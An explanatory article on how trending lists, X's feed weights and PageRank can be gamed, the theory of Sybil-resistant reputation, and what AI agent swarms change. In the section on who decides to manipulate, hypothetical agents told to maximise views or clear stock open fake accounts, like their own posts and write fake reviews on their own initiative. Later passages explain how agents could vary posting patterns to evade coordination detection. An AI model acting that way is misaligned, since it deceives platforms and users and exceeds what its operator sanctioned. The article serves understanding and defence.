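# AI Agents and the Manipulation of Trending, Recommendation and Search Rankings

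## How ranking systems choose what people see, and what counts as gaming them

Ranking manipulation is the practice of distorting the measurements that online services use to decide what to show. A ranking system is software that orders items such as posts, web pages, videos or products. The order largely determines each item's reach, which is the number of real people the system shows it to. To set the order, the software measures ranking signals such as likes, comments, links, viewing time and the words on the page. Anyone who can fake a signal with little money or effort gets attention that others have to earn, or buy as advertising. People have done this for about as long as ranking systems have existed. Website owners built pages only to link to other pages, sellers bought reviews, and political campaigns invented supporters, which is called astroturfing because it makes organised activity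 look like spontaneous public support.

Until recently, gaming rankings took either human labour or scripted bots, which are accounts that follow fixed rules. An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools and accounts, that plans and carries out many steps without a human directing each one. It can open accounts, write posts, answer replies and change its approach when a post gets little response. How much that matters depends on what each ranking system measures, which varies.

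### Trending lists

A trending list ranks topics by how far current activity stands above the usual level. Platforms seldom publish the exact rule, but a simple version looks like this:

trend score = (x − m) / s

Here x is the number of posts about a topic in the past hour, m is the average hourly number over some earlier period, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the hourly number normally varies. Suppose a football league averages 100,000 posts an hour, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and got 110,000 in the past hour. Its score is 1. A local hashtag that averages 200 posts an hour, with a standard deviation of 50, and got 600 in the past hour has a score of 8. The hashtag scores higher even though it gained only 400 posts over its average, while the league gained 10,000.

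If the system didn't subtract each topic's usual level of activity, the list would show football, the weather and the same few celebrities every day. But the subtraction also lets a quiet topic look like news after very little activity, and a new phrase has no usual level to subtract, so designers have to add safeguards such as a minimum volume or a count of distinct accounts. In Turkey, operators (whoever sets an account, bot or agent to work) put invented topics on Twitter's list by producing short bursts of activity.

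### Recommendation feeds

A recommendation feed builds a separate order for every viewer. The software collects candidate posts, predicts how this viewer would react to each one, combines the predictions into a single number and sorts by it. The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + w₄ × (expected viewing time) + …

A machine-learning model estimates each probability P from past behaviour. P(like), for example, is the estimated chance that a given viewer will like a given post. The company chooses the weights w, and so decides which reactions the feed favours.

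X, formerly Twitter, is the large platform whose ranking weights outsiders can read. Twitter first published them in spring 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that this was the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula, and that most major platforms use the same kind of system. X is therefore a fair example of how feeds work in general, though the exact weights are specific to X.

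Twitter changed the weights in its open-source ranking algorithm almost immediately after publishing them. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics had estimated in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a reply was worth 27 retweets. The replacement file gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, Social Media Today reported. A report to the moderators had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

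X has since rebuilt its feed, and it published code for the new version in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found the code of little use for understanding the platform. A May release described a system that had replaced every hand-designed feature with one large neural network. X published the weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list. The formula is still a weighted sum, but it now combines about sixty predictions, by the count in JOPR's code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, all from a single model called Phoenix. X has kept adjusting the formula. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, on the early December 2026 release, reports a higher weight for likes and a heavier penalty for "not interested". The table compares the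 three versions, with a dash where these accounts give no figure.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
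| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Replies now count for much less, except between people who follow each other. If the two users follow each other and the post is original, X adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20. Copying a link counted forty times as much as a like in August, but the ratio fell to about 28 when the weight for likes rose in December. The formula now also counts viewing time. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula seemed not to predict how long a viewer would pause over a post, because optimising for pauses favours material that people stare at but would never recommend. The August 2026 version gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 expected seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

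The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. In August, many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. As an example, suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.002% chance of reporting it (invented figures, but of a plausible size). The four terms are 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.00468, and the score is about 0.085. The report term lowers the score by about a twentieth. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, as Antipov explains, so it needs a huge weight to have any noticeable effect.

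A fake like can change the model's predictions, but it does not add half a point to a post's score. In the 2023 system, the model's inputs included any early engagement with a post, the author, the author's network and the text. If a model has learned that early likes usually come before more likes, it will raise its estimate that real viewers will like the post, whoever gave the early likes. The current system also has a trial for new posts by smaller accounts, which lifts a chosen post to around sixteenth place in strangers' feeds. In August, only authors with fewer than 1,000 followers qualified, but by December the limit was 50,000. On Mick's reading, early likes help to select which post gets the trial.

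Faked complaints seem harder to use. According to comments in the code, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the complainer through the home feed, and it mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. A crowd that follows a link from a group chat and reports the post should therefore have little effect on its ranking. JOPR is rightly cautious about this, because mass reports could still influence moderation or the data on which X trains later models, and the published sum includes neither.

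After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third, and so on towards a floor of 25%. This stops one account from filling a feed, but it does not affect an operator who spreads the same message over many accounts. X has built a rule that would partly address this by showing only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but it was still switched off in December. Separate filters decide whether a post may appear at all, and they are much stricter for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which face 26 additional checks.

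These readings of the code can be trusted only so far, partly because a post's score is not the same as its reach. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that the gain in readers could be smaller or larger than that, since it depends on how users and software respond to each other over time. The 2023 release also left out the trained models. The August 2026 release is 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and outsiders can run parts of it. They still cannot check that the public code is what the website runs, and Mick found at least one switch whose setting is missing from it. Mick had an AI model help read the code at every release, and JOPR's reading was also done with a model's help. This bears directly on agents, because keeping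 up with a changing formula used to take an engineer's time.

### Search engines

A search engine starts from a query, so its first question is whether a page is about the right thing. The usual measures of text relevance count how often the query's words occur in the page and give more weight to rare words than to common ones. That alone is easy to abuse, because the owner of a page controls every word on it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, answered this in 1998 with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages give it:

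PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages in the collection. The sum runs over every page q that links to p. Page q has L(q) links and divides its score equally among them. The damping factor d, which Brin and Page usually set at 0.85, can be read as the probability that a person clicking links at random follows a link at each step. With the remaining probability of 0.15, this surfer gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the collection. PR(p) is the share of time the surfer spends on page p in the long run. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until they settle.

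Links from prominent pages count for more. In a collection of a million pages, a newspaper page with a score of 0.002 and 40 links passes 0.85 × 0.002/40 = 0.0000425 to each page it links to. A new page with no incoming links has the minimum score, 0.15 divided by a million, and passes on 85% of that if it has a single outgoing link. One link from the newspaper page is therefore worth about 333 links from such new pages. Link farms, clusters of pages that exist only to link to a target, worked because even these pages pass on some score, and anyone who can create them for free can create a great many.

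Modern search engines combine text relevance and links with many other signals of reputation, and discount links that look artificial. AI assistants that search the web add a step in which a language model picks a few pages to cite or recommend. Writing or altering content so that the model picks it more often is called generative engine optimisation, and much of it is ordinary editing.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

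People who want an audience often consider how ranking works, and most of what they do about it is harmless. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents X's ranking weights to marketing staff as advice on what to post. A writer who learns from it that copied links count heavily might write guides that people want to send to a friend, which is the kind of content the signal is meant to reward. This is legitimate optimisation because the shares come from real people who want to share the guides.

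Rule-breaking optimisation uses a technique that the platform forbids, though the content and the people behind it may be genuine. The standard example is a real shop that pays other sites to link to it. Search engines treat a link as an endorsement, so an undisclosed paid link is a false endorsement. X has begun to remove the reward for milder cases. It labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and says it leaves predicted replies out of the score of a post with the reply label, although Mick could not confirm that this was already in force.

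Fake engagement is a signal with no interest behind it, such as a thousand likes from accounts that one seller controls. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party controls many identities in a system that treats each as a separate participant. All three formulas above are vulnerable to this to some degree, because they use posts, likes and links as proxies for people.

The line between genuine engagement and gaming is not always clear. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) advised companies to have employees and partners engage with an announcement within ten minutes, to "artificially spike the velocity signal", meaning how fast reactions arrive after publication. The employees are real people using their own accounts, but the purpose is to make engagement requested by management look like spontaneous interest to the ranking system. Meta removes networks for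 what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which involves misleading others about who runs the accounts. Staff who post under their own names would probably not meet that definition, but they would if they posed as unconnected customers. Fan clubs that agree to stream a song at the same hour are similarly hard to classify, though no employer directs them.

People also create false signals without meaning to manipulate anything. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the American election of November 2024. A language model controlled each account, liking posts and following authors while playing an invented person. The likes were literally fake engagement, but the researchers wanted to measure what X recommends to different kinds of user, and they had the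 agents publish nothing to limit their effect on others. It seems right to call something manipulation only when someone falsifies interest or origin in order to change an item's rank. This definition is awkward to apply because it depends on purpose, and a platform sees only the likes.

### What an agent adds to a script

Scripted bots can press a button as often as their owner wants, but their similarity makes them easier to detect. Detection of coordinated accounts relies largely on finding activity too similar to be independent, such as the identical wording and same-second posts that scripts produce. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents remove this weakness. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying tone and content,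 adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

The value of these abilities depends on the ranking formula. Varying the text of posts doesn't directly raise a trend score, which counts posts regardless of content, but it helps them get past filters that remove duplicates. Replies that fit the context matter more in a feed, where a real person may answer them and so produce a genuine signal. An agent that adjusts to feedback can learn what raises a post's ranking without knowing the formula, by trying variants and making more of the ones that spread. Agents also reduce the labour per account. A person who plays ten characters has to remember ten histories and write ten sets of replies, while an agent needs little more than a description of each character.

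Schroeder and colleagues wrote their article as a warning, and much of it concerns what swarms could do. The audit on X by Morosini and colleagues is firmer evidence for part of it. They gave each agent a fixed description drawn from census data and a survey of political types, and the model then decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 showings of posts. The audit shows that a university team could run over a thousand accounts on a real platform, each reacting to what it read, without choosing their individual actions. But the agents wrote nothing and were not trying to reach a larger audience, so the experiment did not test how well such accounts persuade people or climb a ranking.

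X evidently considers machine-written replies a problem already. By December 2026, its automatic spam labels, which last 30 days, included one for replies sent to strangers within seconds and another, "llm slop", for replies written by large language models. These models also have uses that few would object to. Schroeder and colleagues mention tools that help people who lack the time or the language to take part in public debate, provided that the tools are disclosed and impersonate nobody. They also concede that genuine grassroots movements come in bursts and can look much like coordinated campaigns.

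### Who decides to manipulate

The phrase "AI agents manipulating rankings" covers situations that have little in common except the result. Consider a company that sells running shoes.

- The owner sets up 200 accounts with a rule: like everything the company posts within a minute. These are scripted bots, and no language model decides anything.
- The owner tells an agent to run 200 invented customers who praise the shoes. The agent supplies the wording and the timing. The deception was the owner's idea.
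- The owner asks an agent to get the company's posts as many views as possible and says nothing about how. The agent opens extra accounts and likes its own posts.
- The owner asks an agent to clear last year's stock by the end of the month. Nobody has mentioned attention or ranking, but the agent works out that products with good reviews sell faster, and writes some.

The scripted bots do what the owner built them to do, and AI plays no part. With the invented customers, AI changes the cost and quality of something the owner already wanted. The owner has to get a model to comply, so a model that refuses is an obstacle, at least until the owner finds another. The last two cases differ because the manipulation may surprise the person responsible for it. If agents behave this way at all often, many of the people who manipulate rankings will never have meant to, and laws or platform rules that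 depend on the operator's intention will be poorly suited to them. Any remedy would have to come from how developers train agents to pursue goals and how closely operators watch them.

All four can leave the same trace on the platform, a like from an account with no interested person behind it. Telling them apart requires the operator's instructions and a record of what the agent did, preferably with its reasoning. Researchers in a laboratory have these by design, but an investigator who finds a network of accounts on a live platform usually has only the posts and must guess at the rest.

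Even when an agent's instructions are known, it is sometimes unclear whether the agent was told to manipulate a ranking or chose to. "Get as many views as you can" leaves the method open, while "do whatever it takes" slightly pressures the agent to manipulate. Giving the agent a tool for creating accounts during a test, or mentioning that competitors cheat, partly tells it what to do. The strength of a claim that an agent chose to manipulate therefore depends on the evidence that nobody suggested it.

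## What theory says about how easily a ranking can be manipulated

Fake engagement depends on one party posing as many, a problem computer scientists studied before the large social networks existed. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research looked at peer-to-peer systems in which strangers' computers store one another's files. Such a system keeps each file on several machines in case one of them is hostile, but this doesn't help if they are all one machine using several names. Douceur asked how a computer that knows nothing about the others could tell whether two identities belong to different owners.

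If no authority vouches for anyone, the only direct way to test whether members are separate is to give each a task that one machine could not do for two of them at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large file. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with fifty times that member's computing power can pass as fifty members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by solving the puzzle under one name and then reusing the machine for the next.

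Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If any 50 members can admit a new one, an attacker who gets 50 identities accepted can then admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can get 20 identities into a network of 1,000 honest members, by presenting a different identity to each group of 50 at a different time. No large network meets all the conditions that Douceur concluded are necessary for safety without an authority: members must have nearly equal resources, everyone must be tested at once, and each newcomer must be vouched for by more members than there are cheats in the whole system.

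A social media company is an authority, so in principle it could limit each person to one account. In practice, companies mostly check proxies for a person, such as a phone number or an internet address. Douceur warned that designers can rely on such implicit certificates without noticing, and that an unrelated change elsewhere can remove them. One example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman mentions it as a way to stop software from registering accounts by the hundred. In Douceur's terms, it is a resource test in which the resource is human attention, so it no longer limits the number of accounts once software can pass it.

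### Why treating every account alike fails

Instead of checking identities, a platform might look for a scoring rule that fake identities cannot exploit. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no rule in a very broad class, the symmetric reputation functions, is safe from such exploitation. A reputation function takes a network of accounts and the links or ratings between them and gives each account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of connections, not on which account is which. PageRank in its original form is symmetric because it scores pages only by the links between them. Any ranking that counts every like equally is also symmetric.

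*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof. The owner of any account that does not already have the top score can create one fake account for every account in the network and connect the fakes to each other exactly as the originals are connected. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric rule must score both halves the same way, so the attacker's copy of the top account ties with the original for first place. The only symmetric rule that prevents this attack is one that gives every account the same score.

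*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction to quantify the damage. If a web consists of two identical copies and there is no independent reason to trust either, one copy must receive at least half of the total score. That copy could be one the spammer made for free.

This result concerns guarantees. Nobody is going to duplicate the whole web, and the theorem doesn't establish what a realistic attack would require. Some symmetric rules are much harder to manipulate than others, and finding out which ones requires working through the calculations for specific formulas.

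### Two attacks in numbers

For a trending list, assume that posts arrive independently at a steady average rate. The hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, and the trend score becomes

trend score = (x − m) / √m

Suppose a term needs a score of 50 to make the list. If its baseline m is 4 posts an hour, √m is 2 and 100 extra posts are enough. If its baseline is 10,000, √m is 100 and it needs 5,000 extra posts. The popular term normally gets 2,500 times as many posts but needs only 50 times as many extra posts to make the list. An attacker who can choose the term will still choose an obscure one, because 100 posts are easier to fake than 5,000.

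Real posts are not independent, because people react to the same match and to each other. The count for a big topic therefore swings by much more than √m, and the topic is harder to push than the formula suggests. A minimum volume makes obscure terms harder to push too. If the list ignores anything below 1,000 posts an hour, pushing the obscure term takes 996 extra posts, while the popular one takes as many as before.

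The PageRank attack needs a little algebra. A target page and k farm pages exchange links: each farm page links only to the target, the target links only to the farm pages, and nobody else links to any of them. Write T for the target's score and F for the score of each farm page. With N pages in the collection and damping factor d, the PageRank formula gives

T = (1 − d)/N + d × k × F

F = (1 − d)/N + d × T/k

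Putting the expression for F into the equation for T gives T(1 − d²) = (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N. Since 1 − d² is (1 − d)(1 + d), this simplifies to

T = (1 + dk) / ((1 + d)N)

With d = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores about 46.5/N. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so the hundred farm pages multiply the target's score by 310. In a collection of a million pages, about 4,350 farm pages would raise the target's score to 0.002, the same as a newspaper page with that score.

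The farm's links only redistribute existing score. Its 101 pages together hold 101/N, the average for 101 pages, and the links move nearly half of that to the target. The farm pages get their score from the random surfer's jumps. N includes the farm, so the target's score approaches its ceiling of d/(1 + d), or 0.46, only as the farm comes to outnumber the rest of the web. Tang cites a proof that no page can get more than one half in this way, because a surfer on the target has to step onto a farm page before coming back.

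HITS, which Jon Kleinberg published in 1999, is even easier to manipulate. It gives each page a hub score for linking to good pages. Page owners choose their own links, so anyone can create a page with a high hub score. A spammer with many such hubs can link them all to a new page to raise its ranking. Farach-Colton and colleagues report that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007.

### Trust that starts from chosen accounts

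The way to avoid the impossibility result is to stop treating everyone alike. Someone picks a few accounts or pages they have good reason to trust, often called seeds, and trust spreads from those to others. In PageRank, this is a small change. When the surfer gets bored, they always jump to a trusted page instead of a random one. The farm above then scores zero, because no path leads into it.

A spammer now has to acquire pages that already have some score. Once the surfer lands on such a page, the spammer can direct them into the farm and keep them there until the next jump. Jumps come every 1/(1 − d) steps on average, or about 6.7 steps when d is 0.85. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove a matching bound, so pages that hold 0.1% of the total score can yield at most roughly 0.67%. The farm still multiplies the score of the acquired pages, but it can no longer generate score on its own. Search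 engines can also concentrate their spam checks on the pages with the most trusted score, since spammers gain the most from acquiring those.

Traupman describes another asymmetric approach, which uses maximum flow. It treats each statement of trust as a pipe with a fixed capacity, and an account's reputation with a viewer is the most that can flow from the viewer to that account. An attacker can add any number of pipes among fake accounts, but all the flow to them must pass through the few pipes that lead in from honest people. Each viewer gets a different ranking, which suits a feed because it can start from the accounts the viewer follows. X's 25% reduction for accounts the viewer does not follow is a mild step in this direction. The method does not suit a trending list that everybody sees, because that needs starting accounts that everybody accepts.

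Asymmetry alone doesn't guarantee safety. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that stopping the most profitable Sybil attacks requires stricter conditions than those in Cheng and Friedman's positive results. Someone also has to choose the trusted seed accounts. Tang calls the assumption of such accounts "unsatisfying" because it is unclear where they come from or how to make sure none is malicious.

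Seeds also distort the ranking in their own favour. If every jump returns to one trusted page, that page receives at least 15% of the total score whatever its merits. If its fair share was a millionth, its score has been inflated at least 150,000 times. Farach-Colton and colleagues analyse a remedy that they say Google used. It computes a separate ranking from each of several trusted pages, keeps each page's lowest score across those rankings, and rescales the result. Each seed is inflated only in its own ranking, so taking the minimum removes the inflation.

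They prove that this method combines low distortion with high resistance to spam, but the proof requires jumps to be very rare. For a million pages, their distortion theorem requires a jump probability below about 0.00024, compared with the usual 0.15. The guarantee against spam weakens in proportion as jumps get rarer. With 15 seeds, it would not rule out a spammer capturing the entire ranking with pages worth about five millionths of the total. Worst-case constants like these are usually far too pessimistic, so the method may well work much better than the theorem guarantees. Still, the proof is rather weak evidence that the conflict between fairness and security has gone away.

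Newcomers bear most of the harm. A good new page that nobody in the trusted region links to scores zero, the same as the farm, because the ranking cannot distinguish the two. Tang points out that any workable reputation system must put new accounts at some disadvantage, or people with bad reputations would abandon their accounts and start again. In a field experiment by Paul Resnick that Tang cites, an established eBay seller earned 8.1% more under the known identity than under new ones. X's trial for posts by smaller accounts is an attempt to reduce this disadvantage, and it inevitably gives new fake accounts something to gain.

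### Limits on what each rater can change

Seeds require someone to decide in advance whom to trust, but a recommender system can let raters earn trust. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) explains the influence limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami had published the year before. It works separately for each target user, the person receiving recommendations. Whenever somebody rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction for the target. If the target later rates the same item, the system checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse and credits or debits the rater accordingly.

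Based on this record, a rater may do no more harm on the next item than the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand is n, and c is the total damage the designer will tolerate from all of them together.

For example, suppose the worst possible error on one item counts as 1, n = 1,000 and c = 10. A new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01, which gives them almost no influence. If their ratings then improve the target's recommendations by 0.4 in total, the allowance rises to 0.41. An attacker can use up that allowance on one bad recommendation, but must then improve recommendations again to rebuild it. A thousand fake raters cannot do more net damage than ten completely wrong predictions, however the attacker times their ratings.

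The measure counts only the net effect of a rater's advice. A film distributor could have its accounts rate hundreds of other studios' films honestly, then use all the credit they earn to promote its own. The target would have received good advice on balance, and the distributor would still have got what it wanted. The measure also covers only a rating's immediate effect, as Resnick and Sami acknowledge, and not how that rating may mislead later predictions.

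To provide this protection, the system ignores most of what honest raters say at first. Resnick and Sami measure the loss as information and prove that it is at most proportional to log(n/c) per rater. They also prove that no other method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better. A system needs many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from an attacker who guesses at random, so it has to limit everyone's influence until it has them. A recommender that is safe against an attacker with unlimited identities must therefore ignore every rater.

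Because the bound on lost information grows with the logarithm of n/c, it rises much more slowly than the number of fake raters. If cheap agents force a designer to plan for a million fake raters instead of a thousand, with c still at 10, then n/c rises from 100 to 100,000, but the bound grows only by a factor of 2.5.

Few deployed systems have guarantees of this kind. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) wrote that many rely on keeping the algorithm secret or on side information about who is malicious, and compared this to cryptography before it had a theory. Christiano's protocol keeps the worst-case loss to each honest user independent of the number of users, and does so for every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. The protocol is for people deciding whether to interact with each other, which is a different problem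 from ranking a billion posts. The comparison with cryptography is still fair, because a platform that relies on secrecy loses some of its protection when it publishes its formula, and loses more if an agent can infer the formula by experiment.

### Authors who respond to the ranking

Even without false signals, rankings change what honest authors write, so a ranking that is excellent for a fixed set of pages can be poor once authors adjust to it. Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which orders documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. Ran Ben Basat, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) that this principle can be suboptimal when authors compete for rank, and that adding some randomness to the ranking sometimes leaves readers better off.

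In an invented example, 60 of every 100 searches are about cooking and 40 are about plumbing. A strong writer satisfies 90% of readers on either subject, while a weaker one satisfies 80% on cooking and 10% on plumbing. Each writes one page and wants as many readers as possible. The top page on a subject gets all of that subject's readers.

Under the probability ranking principle, the strong writer chooses cooking because they win that topic whatever the weaker writer does. The weaker writer would get no readers there, so they choose plumbing. This satisfies 58 of every 100 readers, 54 who want cooking and 4 who want plumbing. Swapping topics would satisfy 84, but the swap wouldn't last, because the strong writer could always return to cooking and take all 60 readers who want it.

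If the search engine now tosses a coin whenever two pages cover the same subject, moving back to cooking would bring the strong writer only 30 readers on average, fewer than the 40 they have in plumbing, so they stay. The coin toss makes the better arrangement stable, but the writers may not find it, because the bad arrangement is stable too.

Nobody in this game cheats. It is relevant to agents because they could play it faster than people do. A person may take months to notice that a subject has become crowded, while an agent could rewrite a page the same day. Researchers have begun to let language models play ranking contests like this.

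In *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg studied which user behaviours a feed should weight most heavily. They modelled a feed that, like X's, scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. Behaviours differ in how faithfully they reflect what the user values, how hard they are for producers to manipulate, and how accurately they can be predicted. In this model, users do best when the weight goes to faithful behaviours that are easy to predict. Producers as a group do best when it goes to faithful behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because otherwise they all waste effort on gaming the ranking.

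These aims can conflict. A thoughtful reply is probably better evidence than a like that someone valued a post, and it used to be harder to fake because somebody had to write it. Language models have made replies much easier to fake, but genuine replies are still as meaningful as before. The theoretical model implies that a platform in this situation should give replies less weight, as X did, whatever its actual reasons were.

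### What agents change in these models

Schroeder and colleagues forecast in *Science* that swarms of AI agents will manufacture consensus. In their account, the agents like one another's posts and plant the same story in communities that have little contact with each other. People then see apparently unconnected groups agreeing and take the agreement as evidence. The article is a policy essay with no formal model, so anyone testing its forecast against the theory has to work out how the two connect.

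A simple statistical result supports part of the forecast. If n judgements have a correlation of r with each other, their average carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A thousand people who influence each other slightly, with r at 0.1, therefore count as about ten independent opinions, and a thousand accounts run by a single operator count as one. Readers can't observe r, so they have to guess it from how different the voices sound, and agents can vary how they sound.

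What agents do to the cost of an attack depends on the attack. Roughly,

cost = k × (a + b × t)

where k is the number of identities, a is the cost of opening or buying one, b is the cost of running it for a day, and t is the number of days it has to run. Agents cut b, which used to be mostly human labour. They do much less to a, which depends on phone numbers, identity checks and what ready-made accounts sell for. Pushing an obscure term onto a trending list takes an hour, so t is tiny and a script already does the job cheaply. The savings are largest when an account has to behave like a person for months. Unfortunately, that is what the better defences demand. Earning links from trusted people and building up credit with an influence limiter were expensive because they took sustained, plausible activity, and agents make such activity cheap.

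Agents also reduce the similarity that makes scripted bots detectable. Suppose two strangers each post once an hour at a random minute. The chance that they pick the same minute five hours in a row is (1/60)⁵, or about one in 780 million, so such a match is strong evidence of coordination. Agents that vary their posting times would avoid such matches.

However much the accounts vary their behavior, they still have to promote the same thing. A hundred fake posts meant to make a term trend must all contain that term and arrive within an hour, and the pages in a link farm must all link to the same target. Ranking formulas reward this concentration, so an attack can't work without leaving some trace of it, although an agent can hide that trace among a lot of innocent activity.

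The claim about speed seems the weakest. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments, comparing versions of a message and spreading the winners "at machine speed". Agents can write the versions quickly, but finding out which is better takes real readers. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% response rate requires showing each version to about 2,400 people. If the rates are 1% and 1.2%, each version needs about 40,000. Even a thousand experiments an hour of the easier kind would need nearly five million views an hour, and an operator who can already reach that many people has little need for the experiments. Designs that drop losing versions early need fewer views, and agents can apply lessons from one test to the next. Schroeder and colleagues do include the condition "with sufficient signals", but a new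 swarm lacks those signals.

In the models, agents do not change a topic's baseline, the choice of seeds, the weights in a feed or the number of hours people spend reading. An earlier campaign discussed by Schroeder and colleagues shows why this matters. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which agents would remove. But reducing the labour needed for each post would not by itself reach the other 99% of users. Agents would also have to get into communities that the earlier accounts never reached, which Schroeder and colleagues predict but cannot yet demonstrate.

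The paper acknowledges much of this. It describes the harms as conditional, more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages of doubtful origin, and expects platforms to step in if users start leaving. It also says that ranking systems may overreact when feeds fill with machine-written posts, falling back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities would then keep their audience while ordinary people lost theirs, which repeats the newcomer's problem on the scale of public debate.

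Schroeder and colleagues also don't claim to have a dependable defence. Attackers could train swarms to imitate the statistical pattern of a real grassroots movement, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and riskier rather than impossible. Their proposals include stronger proof of identity and small subscription fees, which would raise *a*, the one part of the cost that agents barely reduce. They concede that even requiring proof that a user is human would leave serious gaps. Millions of people online have no identity documents, dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely, and an attacker can hijack an account after a real person has verified it.

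## Experiments on people: whether false popularity and higher rank change choices

In practice, a higher rank is valuable only if people respond to it, although theoretical models of ranking treat it as valuable in itself. People may respond because others seem to like an item or because it is near the top. Researchers test this by randomly changing counts or positions and observing what people do. Good items tend to collect votes and rise anyway, so without randomization researchers couldn't tell whether a popular post became more popular because of its existing popularity or its quality.

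### Download counts in an artificial music market

The best-known experiments of this kind, often called Music Lab, used a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, listen to songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only band and song names, and their choices measured each song's quality. The software assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so large differences between them had to come from people following one another.

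The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second showed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top. In both, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's success was also harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, but it changed the layout and the order together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

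Salganik and Watts followed the 2006 experiment, which used no deception, with *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), in which some of the 12,207 participants saw download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

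In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but some resist and pick what is best. Their choices give later people a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead.

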